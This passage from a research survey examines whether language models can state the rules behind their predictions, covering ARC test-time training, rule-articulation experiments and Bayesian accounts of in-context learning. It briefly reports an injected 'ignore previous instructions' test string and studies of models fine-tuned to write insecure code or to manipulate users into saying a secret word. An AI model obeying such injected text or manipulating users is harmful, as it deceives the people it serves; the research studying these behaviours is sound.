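Test-time training changes a model's weights for each new puzzle. In Li and colleagues' version, the system hides the output of one demonstration at a time and trains the model to predict it from the other demonstrations. It also trains on many altered copies of the puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grids rotated. The model then predicts the output for the real test grid. This training raised the share of puzzles their largest grid predictor solved from 29.1% to 39.25%. Comparing the model's answers across altered copies of the puzzle raised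 it further to 43%, compared with 38% for the program writer.

According to Chollet and colleagues, no grid predictor with frozen weights had scored above 11%. But Li and colleagues report 18% on the contest's private puzzles for a grid predictor without test-time training, so that training may matter somewhat less than the 11% figure implies.

Test-time training stores what the model learns about a puzzle in its weights. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call such weights a "task-specific solver program", but nobody can read them as a rule. The method also led the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1). The winning team, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle with a system built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry.

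Some of the grid predictors that Chollet and colleagues describe are not language models. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, has seven million weights and improves its answer in repeated passes. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It doesn't produce text, so it can't state a rule.

Other systems do search for explicit rules. Eric Pang's system writes Python programs and builds a library of useful pieces as it goes. Jeremy Berman's system writes its solutions as instructions in ordinary language. Both work much like the prompted searches in the previous section. But a language model has to carry out the instructions in Berman's system, and GPT-4's trouble following its own MiniSCAN grammars suggests that a model may not do so reliably.

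Repeated revision can greatly improve a strong commercial model's performance. Chollet and colleagues verified a system from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

Johan Land's 2026 system combines writing programs with predicting answers directly. It uses GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 together, and scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC. The survey labels the system program synthesis, but Land's own paper, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), describes a broader method. The system produces candidate answers through reasoning in text, code, visual methods and long deliberation, and a model then compares the full reasoning behind the candidates and chooses between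 them. The 72.9% therefore doesn't measure program writing alone, since the chosen answer to a puzzle may not come from a program.

By July 2026, reasoning models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *GPT-5.6 Series*. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Chollet and colleagues suggest reading a chain of thought as a program in natural language, but the comparison is loose because a chain of thought may include a rule, several abandoned rules and attempts at the grid itself, and no interpreter runs it to produce the answer. The benchmark counts correct grids, so we cannot determine from the score alone whether a model applied a rule it had written down, ran code or predicted the grid in another way.

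Some evidence of explicit rules comes from a different test, ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to work out how an unfamiliar game works by playing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Such notes are useful in a game played over many turns, and the same model might handle a single grid puzzle differently.

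### Does exact execution explain the difference?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for Li and colleagues' results, arguing that a system generalises beyond its training data only if it computes the rule behind the data. An approximation fitted to examples may be very accurate near those examples and wrong elsewhere. A program that squares a number works for any number, whereas a network trained on the squares of numbers between −3 and 3 drifts away from the right answer outside that range.

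They expect the difference to matter most when a task has several steps. Let εₖ be the largest error that a learned approximation of step k makes on a correct input, and let Lₖ be the most by which step k can magnify an error already present in its input. The error after step k then satisfies

eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖ · eₖ₋₁, with e₀ = 0.

Suppose each step adds an error of at most 0.0001. If no step magnifies earlier errors (L = 1), the total after 20 steps is at most 0.002. If each step can double them (L = 2), the total is at most about 105. If every step is exact (ε = 0), the total error is zero however many steps there are. On this view, programs are good at combining concepts because each part does exactly what it should.

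The formula sets an upper limit, so errors can grow but won't necessarily do so. It also applies less directly to ARC, where every cell has one of ten colours. A grid predictor that gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9 can still output that colour, which removes the small error. Rocha and colleagues would reply that the choice of colour still depends on a fitted boundary, which may be wrong for an unfamiliar grid.

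A closer model for ARC might be a chain of steps that are each right with some probability. If each of 20 independent steps is right 99% of the time, all 20 are right about 82% of the time. A computer running a correct program doesn't accumulate errors this way, so the argument still favours programs for long tasks, though less strongly than the formula suggests.

Rocha and colleagues describe Li and colleagues' findings as their "prediction, arrived at independently". But those findings came out two years earlier, so they are better seen as results the theory explains than as a successful test of it. The advantage in counting fits the theory well. The evidence on combining concepts is weaker, because Li and colleagues did not vary the number of steps in a puzzle while keeping everything else the same. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that further experiments could test this directly.

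The results for test-time training are mixed. Rocha and colleagues accept that it fits neither of their usual cases, a frozen approximation or a structure that people built in by hand. They still class it as approximate, however well it scores, because the answer comes from fitted weights. In Li and colleagues' largest experiment, the combined system's score was 13.75 percentage points higher than the grid predictor's after test-time training. So for at least that share of the puzzles, programs succeeded and grid prediction failed, as we would expect from the theory.

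But the combined system also scored 18.75 percentage points higher than the program writer, so on at least that share of the puzzles, a fitted approximation gave exactly the right grid when the program writer failed. Rocha and colleagues can answer that an approximation is good enough for these puzzles. To make this claim testable, they would need to say in advance which puzzles those are, for example by counting the steps in each one. If they identify them only by which model succeeded, no result could count against the theory.

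Exact execution also helps only once the system has found the right program. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the score was 14% when the program writer sampled fewer than 400 programs and 38% when it sampled 20,000, although the computer ran each program exactly in both cases. Much of the difficulty lies in the search, which relies on a neural network. Rocha and colleagues allow this because a network that only proposes programs does not compute the answer. In Li and colleagues' set-up, proposing a program and computing the answer are less clearly separate, because the network receives the new grid as input when it writes the program.

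Rocha and colleagues also cite the revision loops of 2025 as support, arguing that searching for a program that a computer then runs is symbolic induction, whatever does the searching. This describes Pang's system well, but Chollet and colleagues also use "refinement loop" for test-time training, which adjusts weights and produces no program. Berman's system falls between the two because it searches for an explicit rule but uses a language model to apply that rule to the new grid. By Rocha and colleagues' standard, its answer is still an approximation.

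## Can a model predict correctly without being able to state the rule?

To find out whether a model can predict correctly when it cannot state the rule, an experimenter has to ask the same model for both a rule and a prediction from the same demonstrations. Li and colleagues did not do this with their two ARC models.

### Rules and predictions from one model

Liu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, with three kinds of task:

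- 40 linear functions such as 20x − 13, with five test inputs for each function (200 test items).
- An invented language in which four words stand for colours and two mean "repeat", with 200 test sentences.
- Translation between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online, with 50 test sentences in each direction.

To get a stated rule, they sampled five hypotheses from the model and ranked them. One ranking method asked the model how likely each hypothesis was to be true. Two others used an older model, text-davinci-002, to calculate the probability of the demonstrations, or of their outputs alone, given the hypothesis. For linear functions, they could also run each hypothesis on the demonstrations and pick the one with the smallest error. In the colour language, the model explained one word at a time. For Kalamang, it guessed the translations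 of single words and answered questions about the grammar, such as whether the subject comes before the verb.

On linear functions, GPT-3.5-turbo's success at stating the rule had almost no relation to its success at direct prediction. The correlation was 0.0013. When both results are simply right or wrong, the correlation is

φ = (s − rq) / √(r(1 − r)q(1 − q)),

where r and q are again the shares of correct rules and correct predictions, and s is the share of items with both. A value near zero means that s is close to rq, as it would be if the two results were unrelated. Suppose that the model got 30% of the rules and 20% of the predictions right. It would then have predicted correctly with a wrong rule on about 14% of items (0.2 × 0.7).

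Liu and colleagues take the near-zero correlation to mean that GPT-3.5-turbo may be able to predict outputs without identifying the function, or the reverse. But noise could also produce this correlation. The model sampled its hypotheses with some randomness, and an arithmetic error can make a direct prediction wrong. If chance decides most of the results, performance on the two tasks will look unrelated even if the model uses the same knowledge for both.

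Liu and colleagues could not run the test on GPT-4-turbo because it chose correct rules too consistently. (If r = 1, the denominator of the formula is zero.) So for linear functions, the evidence for this kind of mismatch between a model's predictions and its stated rules comes from the weaker model.

GPT-4-turbo seems to have had the opposite problem. It consistently chose the right function when asked for a rule, but only 30% of its direct predictions were right. Its accuracy rose to 96% when Liu and colleagues put the true function in the prompt, so arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle. When GPT-4-turbo only had to give the output, it seems either not to have found the function or not to have used it.

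Liu and colleagues tested both GPT models on the colour language, one word at a time. They found few reliable correlations between explaining a word correctly and doing well on sentences containing it, and not all were in the same direction. With one ranking method, GPT-4-turbo's correlation was positive for "dax" (0.19) but negative for "wif" (−0.25). Both words stand for a colour, so it's hard to see why knowing one would help and knowing the other would hurt.

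For Kalamang, correct guesses about single words were weakly correlated with better translations, at 0.17 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.12 for GPT-4-turbo, which was just short of statistical significance. Liu and colleagues scored each translation by how many short runs of characters it shared with the correct one, so a single correct word could raise the score of a translation that was otherwise wrong.

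### Explaining a rule the model already follows

A stricter test is to check that the model's answers follow a known rule before asking it to state the rule. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces a dataset for this purpose called ArticulateRules. Each input is a string of words, usually five, labelled "True" or "False" according to a rule. There are 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "ends with the word 'sharp'". The prompt tells the model that the pattern is very simple and can be explained in plain English.

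A model could label ordinary strings correctly using a slightly different rule from the intended one. Sherburn and colleagues therefore also tested the model on strings altered in ways that did not appear in its demonstrations. Some alterations put a word in capitals, replaced it with a synonym or split it with a space. Another replaced the whole string with a command to ignore previous instructions and answer "True".

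They then asked the model for the rule in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, it chose between two rules, only one of which fit the demonstrations. In the free-form version, it had to write the rule itself.

The table gives results for five OpenAI models that learned from 64 labelled strings in the prompt. Each model's scores cover the three kinds of rule for which it classified ordinary strings most accurately.

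| Model | Classifying ordinary strings | Classifying altered strings | Choosing the rule from two | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8% | 82.2% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Babbage | 91.7% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Curie | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

GPT-3 labelled about nine in ten altered strings correctly, but wrote the right rule only 7% of the time and did no better than guessing when choosing between two rules. This is much stronger evidence that a model can predict well without being able to state the rule than a correlation near zero is. GPT-4 shows a similar but smaller gap.

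The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is harder to interpret. The two models may have had to explain different rules, since each was tested on its own best three. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, while the GPT-3 models in this test had only learned to continue text. Sherburn and colleagues argue that this difference in training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 still explained its rules poorly after they had fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of the task). But fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of one task differs from general training in answering questions.

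Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 classified ordinary strings with more than 90% accuracy for only five of the 29 kinds of rule. After fine-tuning on 300 examples, it did so for 20. Sherburn and colleagues then kept ten kinds of rule that it now classified perfectly and trained it on 500 more examples with altered strings. After that, it scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten. Each prompt still contained 32 labelled strings, so the model was learning to classify by whatever rule those strings followed and did not have to store one particular rule in its weights.

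This model wrote none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. Sherburn and colleagues then trained it on correct explanations for nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. It still scored zero on seven of the ten, and scored 40%, 15% and 5% on the other three. More varied explanations, and examples with written reasoning, made no significant difference.

The model did better on multiple choice, scoring above 50% for six of the ten kinds of rule before any training on explanations. It scored only 8% for "does not start with the word W" and 17% for "does not contain the word W". Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have systematically preferred the wrong option for these two. It may have favoured rules that describe a word as present, whatever the labels were. After training on multiple-choice questions about other rules, it scored 73% and 92%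 on these two, and above 50% on nine of the ten.

### Comparison with implicit learning in people

People can also learn patterns that they can't explain, which psychologists call implicit learning. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, trace research on this to Arthur Reber, who showed in 1967 that people can unconsciously pick up patterns from an artificial grammar. Such a grammar is a set of rules about which symbols can follow which. For example, it might allow the string "X X V J" but not "X X T J".

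Ma and Xu adapted three later experiments of this type for GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. After each test, they asked the models what patterns they had noticed.

One experiment taught models the plurals of invented nouns. Some nouns took the regular ending "-ka", and the others each took a different irregular ending. The models then gave plurals for new nouns. When five of the nine taught nouns were regular, o3-mini used "-ka" for 76% of the new nouns and identified it as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. GPT-4o used "-ka" for 42% of the new nouns but never identified it as the regular ending, although in six runs it recognised that there was some regular pattern.

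This looks like implicit learning in GPT-4o, but its predictions were also poor. In the version with only three regular nouns, it used "-ka" just 5% of the time. The models' explanations were also somewhat related to their behaviour. In the same version, o3-mini used "-ka" more often in runs where it identified the suffix (a correlation of 0.66).

In another experiment, each sentence had two phrases, each made up of a short marker word followed by a content word. Each marker could go only with certain content words. The models saw 24 correct sentences and then judged 96 new ones. GPT-4o could explain that there were markers and content words, but not which marker went with which content word.

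Ma and Xu say that these explanations mirrored GPT-4o's judgements, but they also report that it accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones. The only error in some of the incorrect sentences was a marker paired with the wrong content word, so GPT-4o's judgements seem to have depended on pairings that it couldn't state. It might have accepted only pairs of words that it had seen together, without using any rule about which classes of words belong together.

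The o3-mini model rejected nearly every sentence. In many runs, it explained that it had found no general rule and had accepted a sentence only if it matched one of the examples. This is a poor way to learn a language, but the explanation accurately describes the model's predictions. The explanation would still fail if it were scored on whether it stated the intended rule.

In the last experiment, the models judged strings from two artificial grammars, one easier than the other, and learned after each judgement whether they were right. Both models improved with practice, as people do. They judged strings from the easier grammar more accurately and also answered more questions about its rules correctly, so in this experiment better prediction came with better explanation.

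The comparison with people is limited because they have to remember the examples, while a language model still has all of them in its prompt when it answers the questions. A participant in an experiment like Reber's may be unable to explain a pattern because the examples have faded from memory. A model can look for the rule again when asked to explain it, so a correct explanation may be something it has just worked out rather than a report of how it made its earlier judgements.

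### Stating what a model learned in training

Removing the examples from the prompt avoids this problem. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on many separate examples, none of which asked for the underlying pattern. They then asked the models about the pattern, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. They call inferring a pattern this way "inductive out-of-context reasoning".

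In one task, the models learned distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". Each training example gave only one distance or direction, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, and four other code numbers stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. When Treutlein and colleagues asked which city a code number meant, GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time on average.

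In another task, closer to the number functions in this report, GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions, such as x + 14 and x mod 2 (the remainder after dividing x by 2), each with a random six-letter name. Most training examples gave one input and its output, or combined a function with others. The model could then write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions. These included functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which are less likely to have appeared often in its original training data. It had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add, such as 20x − 13.

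When the functions had no names, GPT-3.5 was also much better at predicting their outputs than at identifying them. Treutlein and colleagues picked two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and each training example gave three input-output pairs from one of them. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they did poorly, although still better than chance, on multiple-choice questions that asked for the two functions. A name like "City 50337" may give the model something to associate with what it learns, and it also makes clear what the question is about.

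Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. Its answers were worse than the fine-tuned model's on all five tasks, and it essentially failed on three. This shows that a model may be able to state a pattern it learned in training even if it can't find the same pattern in its prompt. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally a better way to get a model to state a rule, because the researchers did not try to improve the prompts or let the model reason in writing.

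*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models could describe the behaviour they had learned, although nobody had trained them to report it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to prefer risky gambles to safe rewards, then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. All of its answers described the trained behaviour. For a model trained to write insecure code, 82% of the answers did. Another model learned to get a user to say a secret word without using the word itself. Its answers fitted the word 72% of the time when the word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

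The model may not need to know much about itself to produce these results. Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results without fine-tuning by adding a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's internal activity. The model's answers described the trained behaviour 100% of the time for risk, 87% for insecure code, and 66% and 61% for the two secret words. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that in many experiments of this type, fine-tuning essentially adds a constant vector that steers the model towards a general concept.

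If the vector steers the model towards "risk", it can make the model both choose risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The description matches the behaviour because both have the same cause, so the model does not need to examine its own choices. This description is enough for someone who only wants to know how the model will behave, but the match depends on the model already having a concept that fits the behaviour. This may be why GPT-3.5 could define x + 14 more easily than functions with several parts, although nobody has shown that a single vector explains the results on functions.

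A test on a newer model found that a much broader self-description also matched behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models behave harmfully, and then on data known to reverse the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round of training and less harmful after the second. But a model can rate its general harmfulness correctly without being able to say what it will do with a particular input.

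Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models trained on self-descriptions became much better at predicting a measure of their own tendency to agree with statements, but the training also changed that tendency. A model could therefore accurately describe how it behaved before training but not how it behaves now. The paper recommends measuring the behaviour again after training and comparing the description with the new measurement.

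### Why a model may fail to state a rule

A failed explanation can have at least three causes: the person or program grading it may wrongly reject it, the model may have no rule to state, or the model may represent the rule but be unable to put it into words.

Marking errors probably don't explain GPT-3's failures on ArticulateRules. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark the free-form answers, and it agreed with a human marker about 95% of the time. A 5% error rate could not turn mostly correct explanations into a score of zero. The researchers also read through hundreds of explanations, looking for rules that differed from the intended one but still described the model's behaviour, and found none.

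Some of the wrong explanations were close, however. For the rule "contains the word 'throw' at least 3 times", the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote that the input repeats "throw" and contains "throw". The marker was right to reject this explanation, because a string with "throw" exactly twice fits the model's rule but not the intended one. But the two rules give the same label to every other string, so the explanation would still predict many of the model's answers. Marking each explanation as right or wrong misses this partial agreement, which could be measured by comparing the stated rule's labels with the model's own.

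GPT-3 may have had no rule to state, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may only have taught it a simple calculation, which it has no way to describe, for turning its final internal activity into a label, but they did not test this. In *MIRAGE*, GPT-4o predicted outputs correctly more often than it stated rules correctly, which could also happen if its predictions did not come from a rule.

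One of their other tests makes this more plausible. They repeated the training without one kind of alteration, then tested the model on it. When they left out strings with formatting symbols, such as asterisks around a word, the model scored above 90% for only three of the ten kinds of rule. It did so for six when they left out strings with extra spaces inside words, and for all ten when they left out strings that contained a false instruction. For the rule "contains the word W and a digit", its accuracy on strings with formatting symbols was only 50%. So the model's answers did not always follow the intended rule on new kinds of string. An accurate explanation of its behaviour might have been longer and messier than the one the marker was looking for.

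To show that a model represents a rule it can't state, we need other evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues trained each model on single flips of a coin that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. The models were not very accurate when asked for the probability of heads, but those trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had therefore learned something about the coin that their most likely answer often did not show.

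The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also suggests that putting a pattern into words is a separate skill from predicting new cases. On three of the tasks, including the coins, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at predicting new cases like those it had trained on, but it was better at answering questions about the underlying pattern.

Multiple-choice results are weaker evidence that a model knows a rule it can't state. On ArticulateRules, GPT-4 always picked the right rule from two options but wrote it only 72% of the time, which could mean it knew the rule and sometimes failed to express it. But the labelled strings were still in the prompt, so GPT-4 could have checked both options against them without having used either rule to classify anything. Sherburn and colleagues propose testing whether the same internal activity is involved when the model classifies strings and when it explains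 the rule. If it is, the explanation is more likely to describe how the model made its predictions.

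## What do a model's predictions follow if not one rule?

GPT-3 labelled strings correctly by rules that it could not write down, so something other than its stated rules must have guided its predictions. Such a model might follow one rule that it never states, combine several candidate rules, or compare the new input with the demonstrations. Each of these can give the right answer for a single input, so telling them apart takes many inputs.

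### Stating and predicting from the same demonstrations

In *MIRAGE*, Li and colleagues asked models either to state a rule or to predict an output from the same demonstrations. In each task, one of five operations turns one list of digits into another.

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | replaces a number with a sum of numbers in the list | [x, y, z] → [x, x + y, z] |
| Copy | copies a number to another position | [x, y, z] → [x, x, z] |
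| Map | multiplies a number by k and adds b | [x, y, z] → [x, ky + b, z] |
| Pad | fills positions with a constant | [x, y, z] → [x, c, c] |
| Swap | exchanges positions | [x, y, z] → [z, y, x] |

The same tasks also appear as word problems (someone trades chairs, tables and pens at a market), as Python functions, and as strings of letters, where adding means joining letters. The models have to give the rule in reply to one prompt and the output for a new input in reply to another. The commercial models made no mistakes in a separate check of the arithmetic, so calculation mistakes should explain few of their errors.

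The table shows results for plain lists with five demonstrations. Each cell gives the share of rules the model stated correctly, then the share of outputs it predicted correctly.

| Model | Lists of 3 | Lists of 5 | Lists of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.44 / 0.79 | 0.22 / 0.65 | 0.24 / 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 / 0.68 | 0.35 / 0.58 | 0.33 / 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.47 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.46 / 0.42 |
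| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.01 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.06 |

Across all four formats, predictions scored higher than stated rules in 56 of 60 comparisons and tied in one. Stated rules scored higher in the other three, all shown in the table: GPT-4 on lists of eight, and Llama 3 8B on lists of five and eight. Li and colleagues conclude that models are "poor rule-based reasoners" whose correct predictions mostly do not depend on finding the correct rule.

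### How much the gap shows

A wrong rule can still give the right answer, so the gap does not show that the models used no rule. Suppose the intended rule is [A, B, C] → [B+C, B+C, C] and a model follows [A+C, B+C, C] instead. For the input [3, 3, 7], the model's rule gives [10, 10, 7], which is correct because the first two numbers are equal. For [3, 4, 7], it gives [10, 11, 7], but the correct answer is [11, 11, 7].

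Such luck would have to be common to explain the whole gap. Claude 3.5 predicted correctly in 79% of the three-number tasks and stated the right rule in 44%. If both scores come from the same tasks, it made a correct prediction but stated a wrong rule in at least 35% of them, or about five in eight of the tasks where its rule was wrong. The wrong rule in the example gives the right output for only one input in ten. Rules with smaller mistakes would do so more often, but Li and colleagues scored rules and predictions separately and did not check what the wrong rules gave for the test inputs. The model might also have predicted with a different rule from the one it stated, since it was prompted for each separately.

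Another possibility is that outputs are easier to guess than rules. To check this, Li and colleagues changed one of three demonstrations so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.50 to 0.13 for stating rules and from 0.66 to 0.15 for predictions. Claude 3.5's scores fell from 0.37 to 0.07 for rules and from 0.65 to 0.22 for predictions. Because the scores on both tasks fell by similar proportions, Li and colleagues conclude that predicting is not the easier task. The test does show that the models' answers depended on the demonstrations, but it doesn't rule out that predicting is easier, since two tasks can depend equally on the demonstrations and still differ in difficulty.

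The gap also shrinks when the model has seen examples of the kind of rule to write. With five solved tasks in the prompt, GPT-4o's score for stating rules on lists rose from 0.46 to 0.63, while its score for predictions stayed at 0.76. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 8,000 samples in one format at a time. The model then scored higher on stating rules than on predicting outputs in the format it had trained on (0.89 against 0.82 for lists). The test had only 100 examples, so this difference may be noise. Even so, the large gaps in the main experiment may be partly due to unfamiliarity with writing rules.

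Li and colleagues then added demonstrations one at a time and recorded when a model first stated the right rule and when it first gave the right output for a fixed input. The right output nearly always came first. We would expect this if the model did not need the rule, but also if an early, wrong rule happened to work for that input.

### Demonstrations close to the new input

Li and colleagues suggest that models instead rely on "neighbours", demonstrations whose inputs are close to the new one. They define the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position:

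d(x, x′) = maxₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ|.

The lists [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are therefore at distance 1. Li and colleagues compared random demonstrations with demonstrations that were all near the new input, all near it in only some positions, or all far from it in every position. The table gives the share of correct predictions for lists of five numbers, with five demonstrations and "near" meaning a distance of at most 1.

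| Demonstrations | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Near in every position | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Near in some positions | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Far in every position | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

GPT-4o did best with near demonstrations and worst with far ones in all four formats, whether it had three, five or eight demonstrations. With only three, Claude 3.5 did about as well with far demonstrations (0.50) as with random ones (0.49).

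A model could not get these scores just by copying the nearest output. The input [3, 4, 7] is close to the demonstration [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7], but its correct output is [11, 11, 7]. To get from one output to the other, a model has to work out what happens when the second number goes up by one, which is already part of the rule. The test with the broken demonstration also counts against copying. If GPT-4o had used only the nearest of its three demonstrations, changing one at random should have spoiled about a third of its correct answers, but it spoiled more than three-quarters of them.

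A model that followed a single, imperfect rule would also benefit from near demonstrations. Suppose every demonstration ends in 7. The rule [A, B, C] → [B+7, B+7, C] fits them all and gives the right output for any new list ending in 7, but it fails on lists with other endings, which the demonstrations don't include. Near demonstrations make it more likely that the model's rule works for the new input.

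The same objection applies to another experiment by Li and colleagues. After GPT-4o predicted one output correctly, they tested it on five more inputs from the same task. In one setting with near demonstrations, it correctly predicted the outputs for over 90% of inputs within distance 1. Its accuracy fell as the inputs spread out, to around 50% over the full range in another setting. Li and colleagues call this localised reasoning, but the "+7" rule would also give right answers nearby and wrong ones further away.

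Li and colleagues also looked at inputs that models had predicted correctly when given only far demonstrations. When told to write a rule and apply it to these inputs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were right about 74% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that models turn to rules when they have no near demonstrations to use. They give no matching figure for inputs with near demonstrations, so we cannot tell whether the models relied on rules less in those cases.

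One experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to explain by a single abstract rule. They gave the demonstrations in one format and the new input in another, such as a list and then a word problem. The rule was the same, but accuracy was highest when the formats matched. Part of the loss could come from translating between formats, which a person using a rule would also have to do.

Statisticians have a standard method for predicting from similarity, called kernel regression, and *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) applies this idea to language models. In its usual form, the prediction is a weighted average of the outputs in the demonstrations:

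ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The weight K(x, xᵢ) is larger when x and xᵢ are more alike, and the formula contains no rule. For the number pairs (−10, −213), (9, 167) and (4, 67), the weighted average of the outputs cannot exceed 167 with any positive weights. A model that answers 287 for the input 15 must be doing more than averaging the outputs it has seen.

### Averaging over several rules

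A model might also use several rules at once. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suppose that each document in a model's training data follows a hidden concept. In short biographies, for example, a nationality and then an occupation usually follow the name. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer that concept. When a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then mentions Marie Curie, the model can infer that nationalities follow names and answer "Polish".

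*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) expresses this account as a sum over separate concepts. If we treat each concept as a rule h, this is the sum given earlier for an ideal reasoner, except that the model never has to write h down. The sum weights each rule's prediction by the rule's posterior probability, p(h | D), which depends on how plausible the rule was before the demonstrations and how well it predicts them.

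With enough demonstrations, a model's predictions may follow one rule. Suppose the true rule makes each demonstration twice as likely as a rival does. The rival's weight relative to the true rule then halves with every demonstration, and after ten it is about a thousandth of what it was. Xie and colleagues prove that the weight of concepts distinct enough from the true one shrinks in a similar way, and that the model then predicts as if it had selected a single concept.

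The demonstrations do not change the relative weight of rules that fit all of them exactly, such as 20x − 13 and its cubic alternative.

The proof makes three strong assumptions: the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving between unseen states; the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data; and the language model has learned the training distribution exactly. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks' predictions improved with more and longer examples, consistent with the theory. These results show that in-context learning can arise this way, but not that it does in models trained on ordinary text.

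### Answers that none of the rules gives

If a model averages over rules, its answers may not match any single rule. Suppose three rules have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and label three new inputs as follows.

| | Probability | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| Rule B | 0.3 | yes | no | yes |
| Rule C | 0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| Averaged probability of "yes" | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
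| Most likely label | | yes | yes | yes |

For the first input, rules A and B give "yes", so the probability of "yes" is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. "Yes" is also the more likely label for the other two inputs, but no single rule gives "yes" for all three.

Suppose someone asks the model for its rule, and it truthfully reports the most probable one, rule A. They will expect "no" for the third input, but the model will answer "yes". Reporting rule B would mislead them about the second input, and rule C about the first. The model could describe its predictions correctly by giving all three rules with their probabilities, but someone who asks for "the rule" is asking for only one.

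Averaging is a sensible way to predict. If one of the three rules is true and the probabilities are right, the averaged labels are correct two-thirds of the time, compared with 60% for rule A. But the averaged labels are never all correct, whereas rule A has a 40% chance of getting all three labels right. Averaging therefore has higher raw accuracy but lower task accuracy, the two measures that Qiu and colleagues report.

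The example also assumes a separate prompt for each input. If the model labels all three in one response, it may treat its earlier answers as evidence. After it answers "yes" to the first, only rules A and B remain, and A has a probability of 0.4/0.7 = 57%. It therefore answers "yes" to the second, which leaves only rule A, and then "no" to the third, so all three answers match rule A. An experimenter who collects several predictions in one response could find perfect agreement with a rule that the model does not follow when it gets a separate prompt for each input.

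### Tests of the Bayesian account

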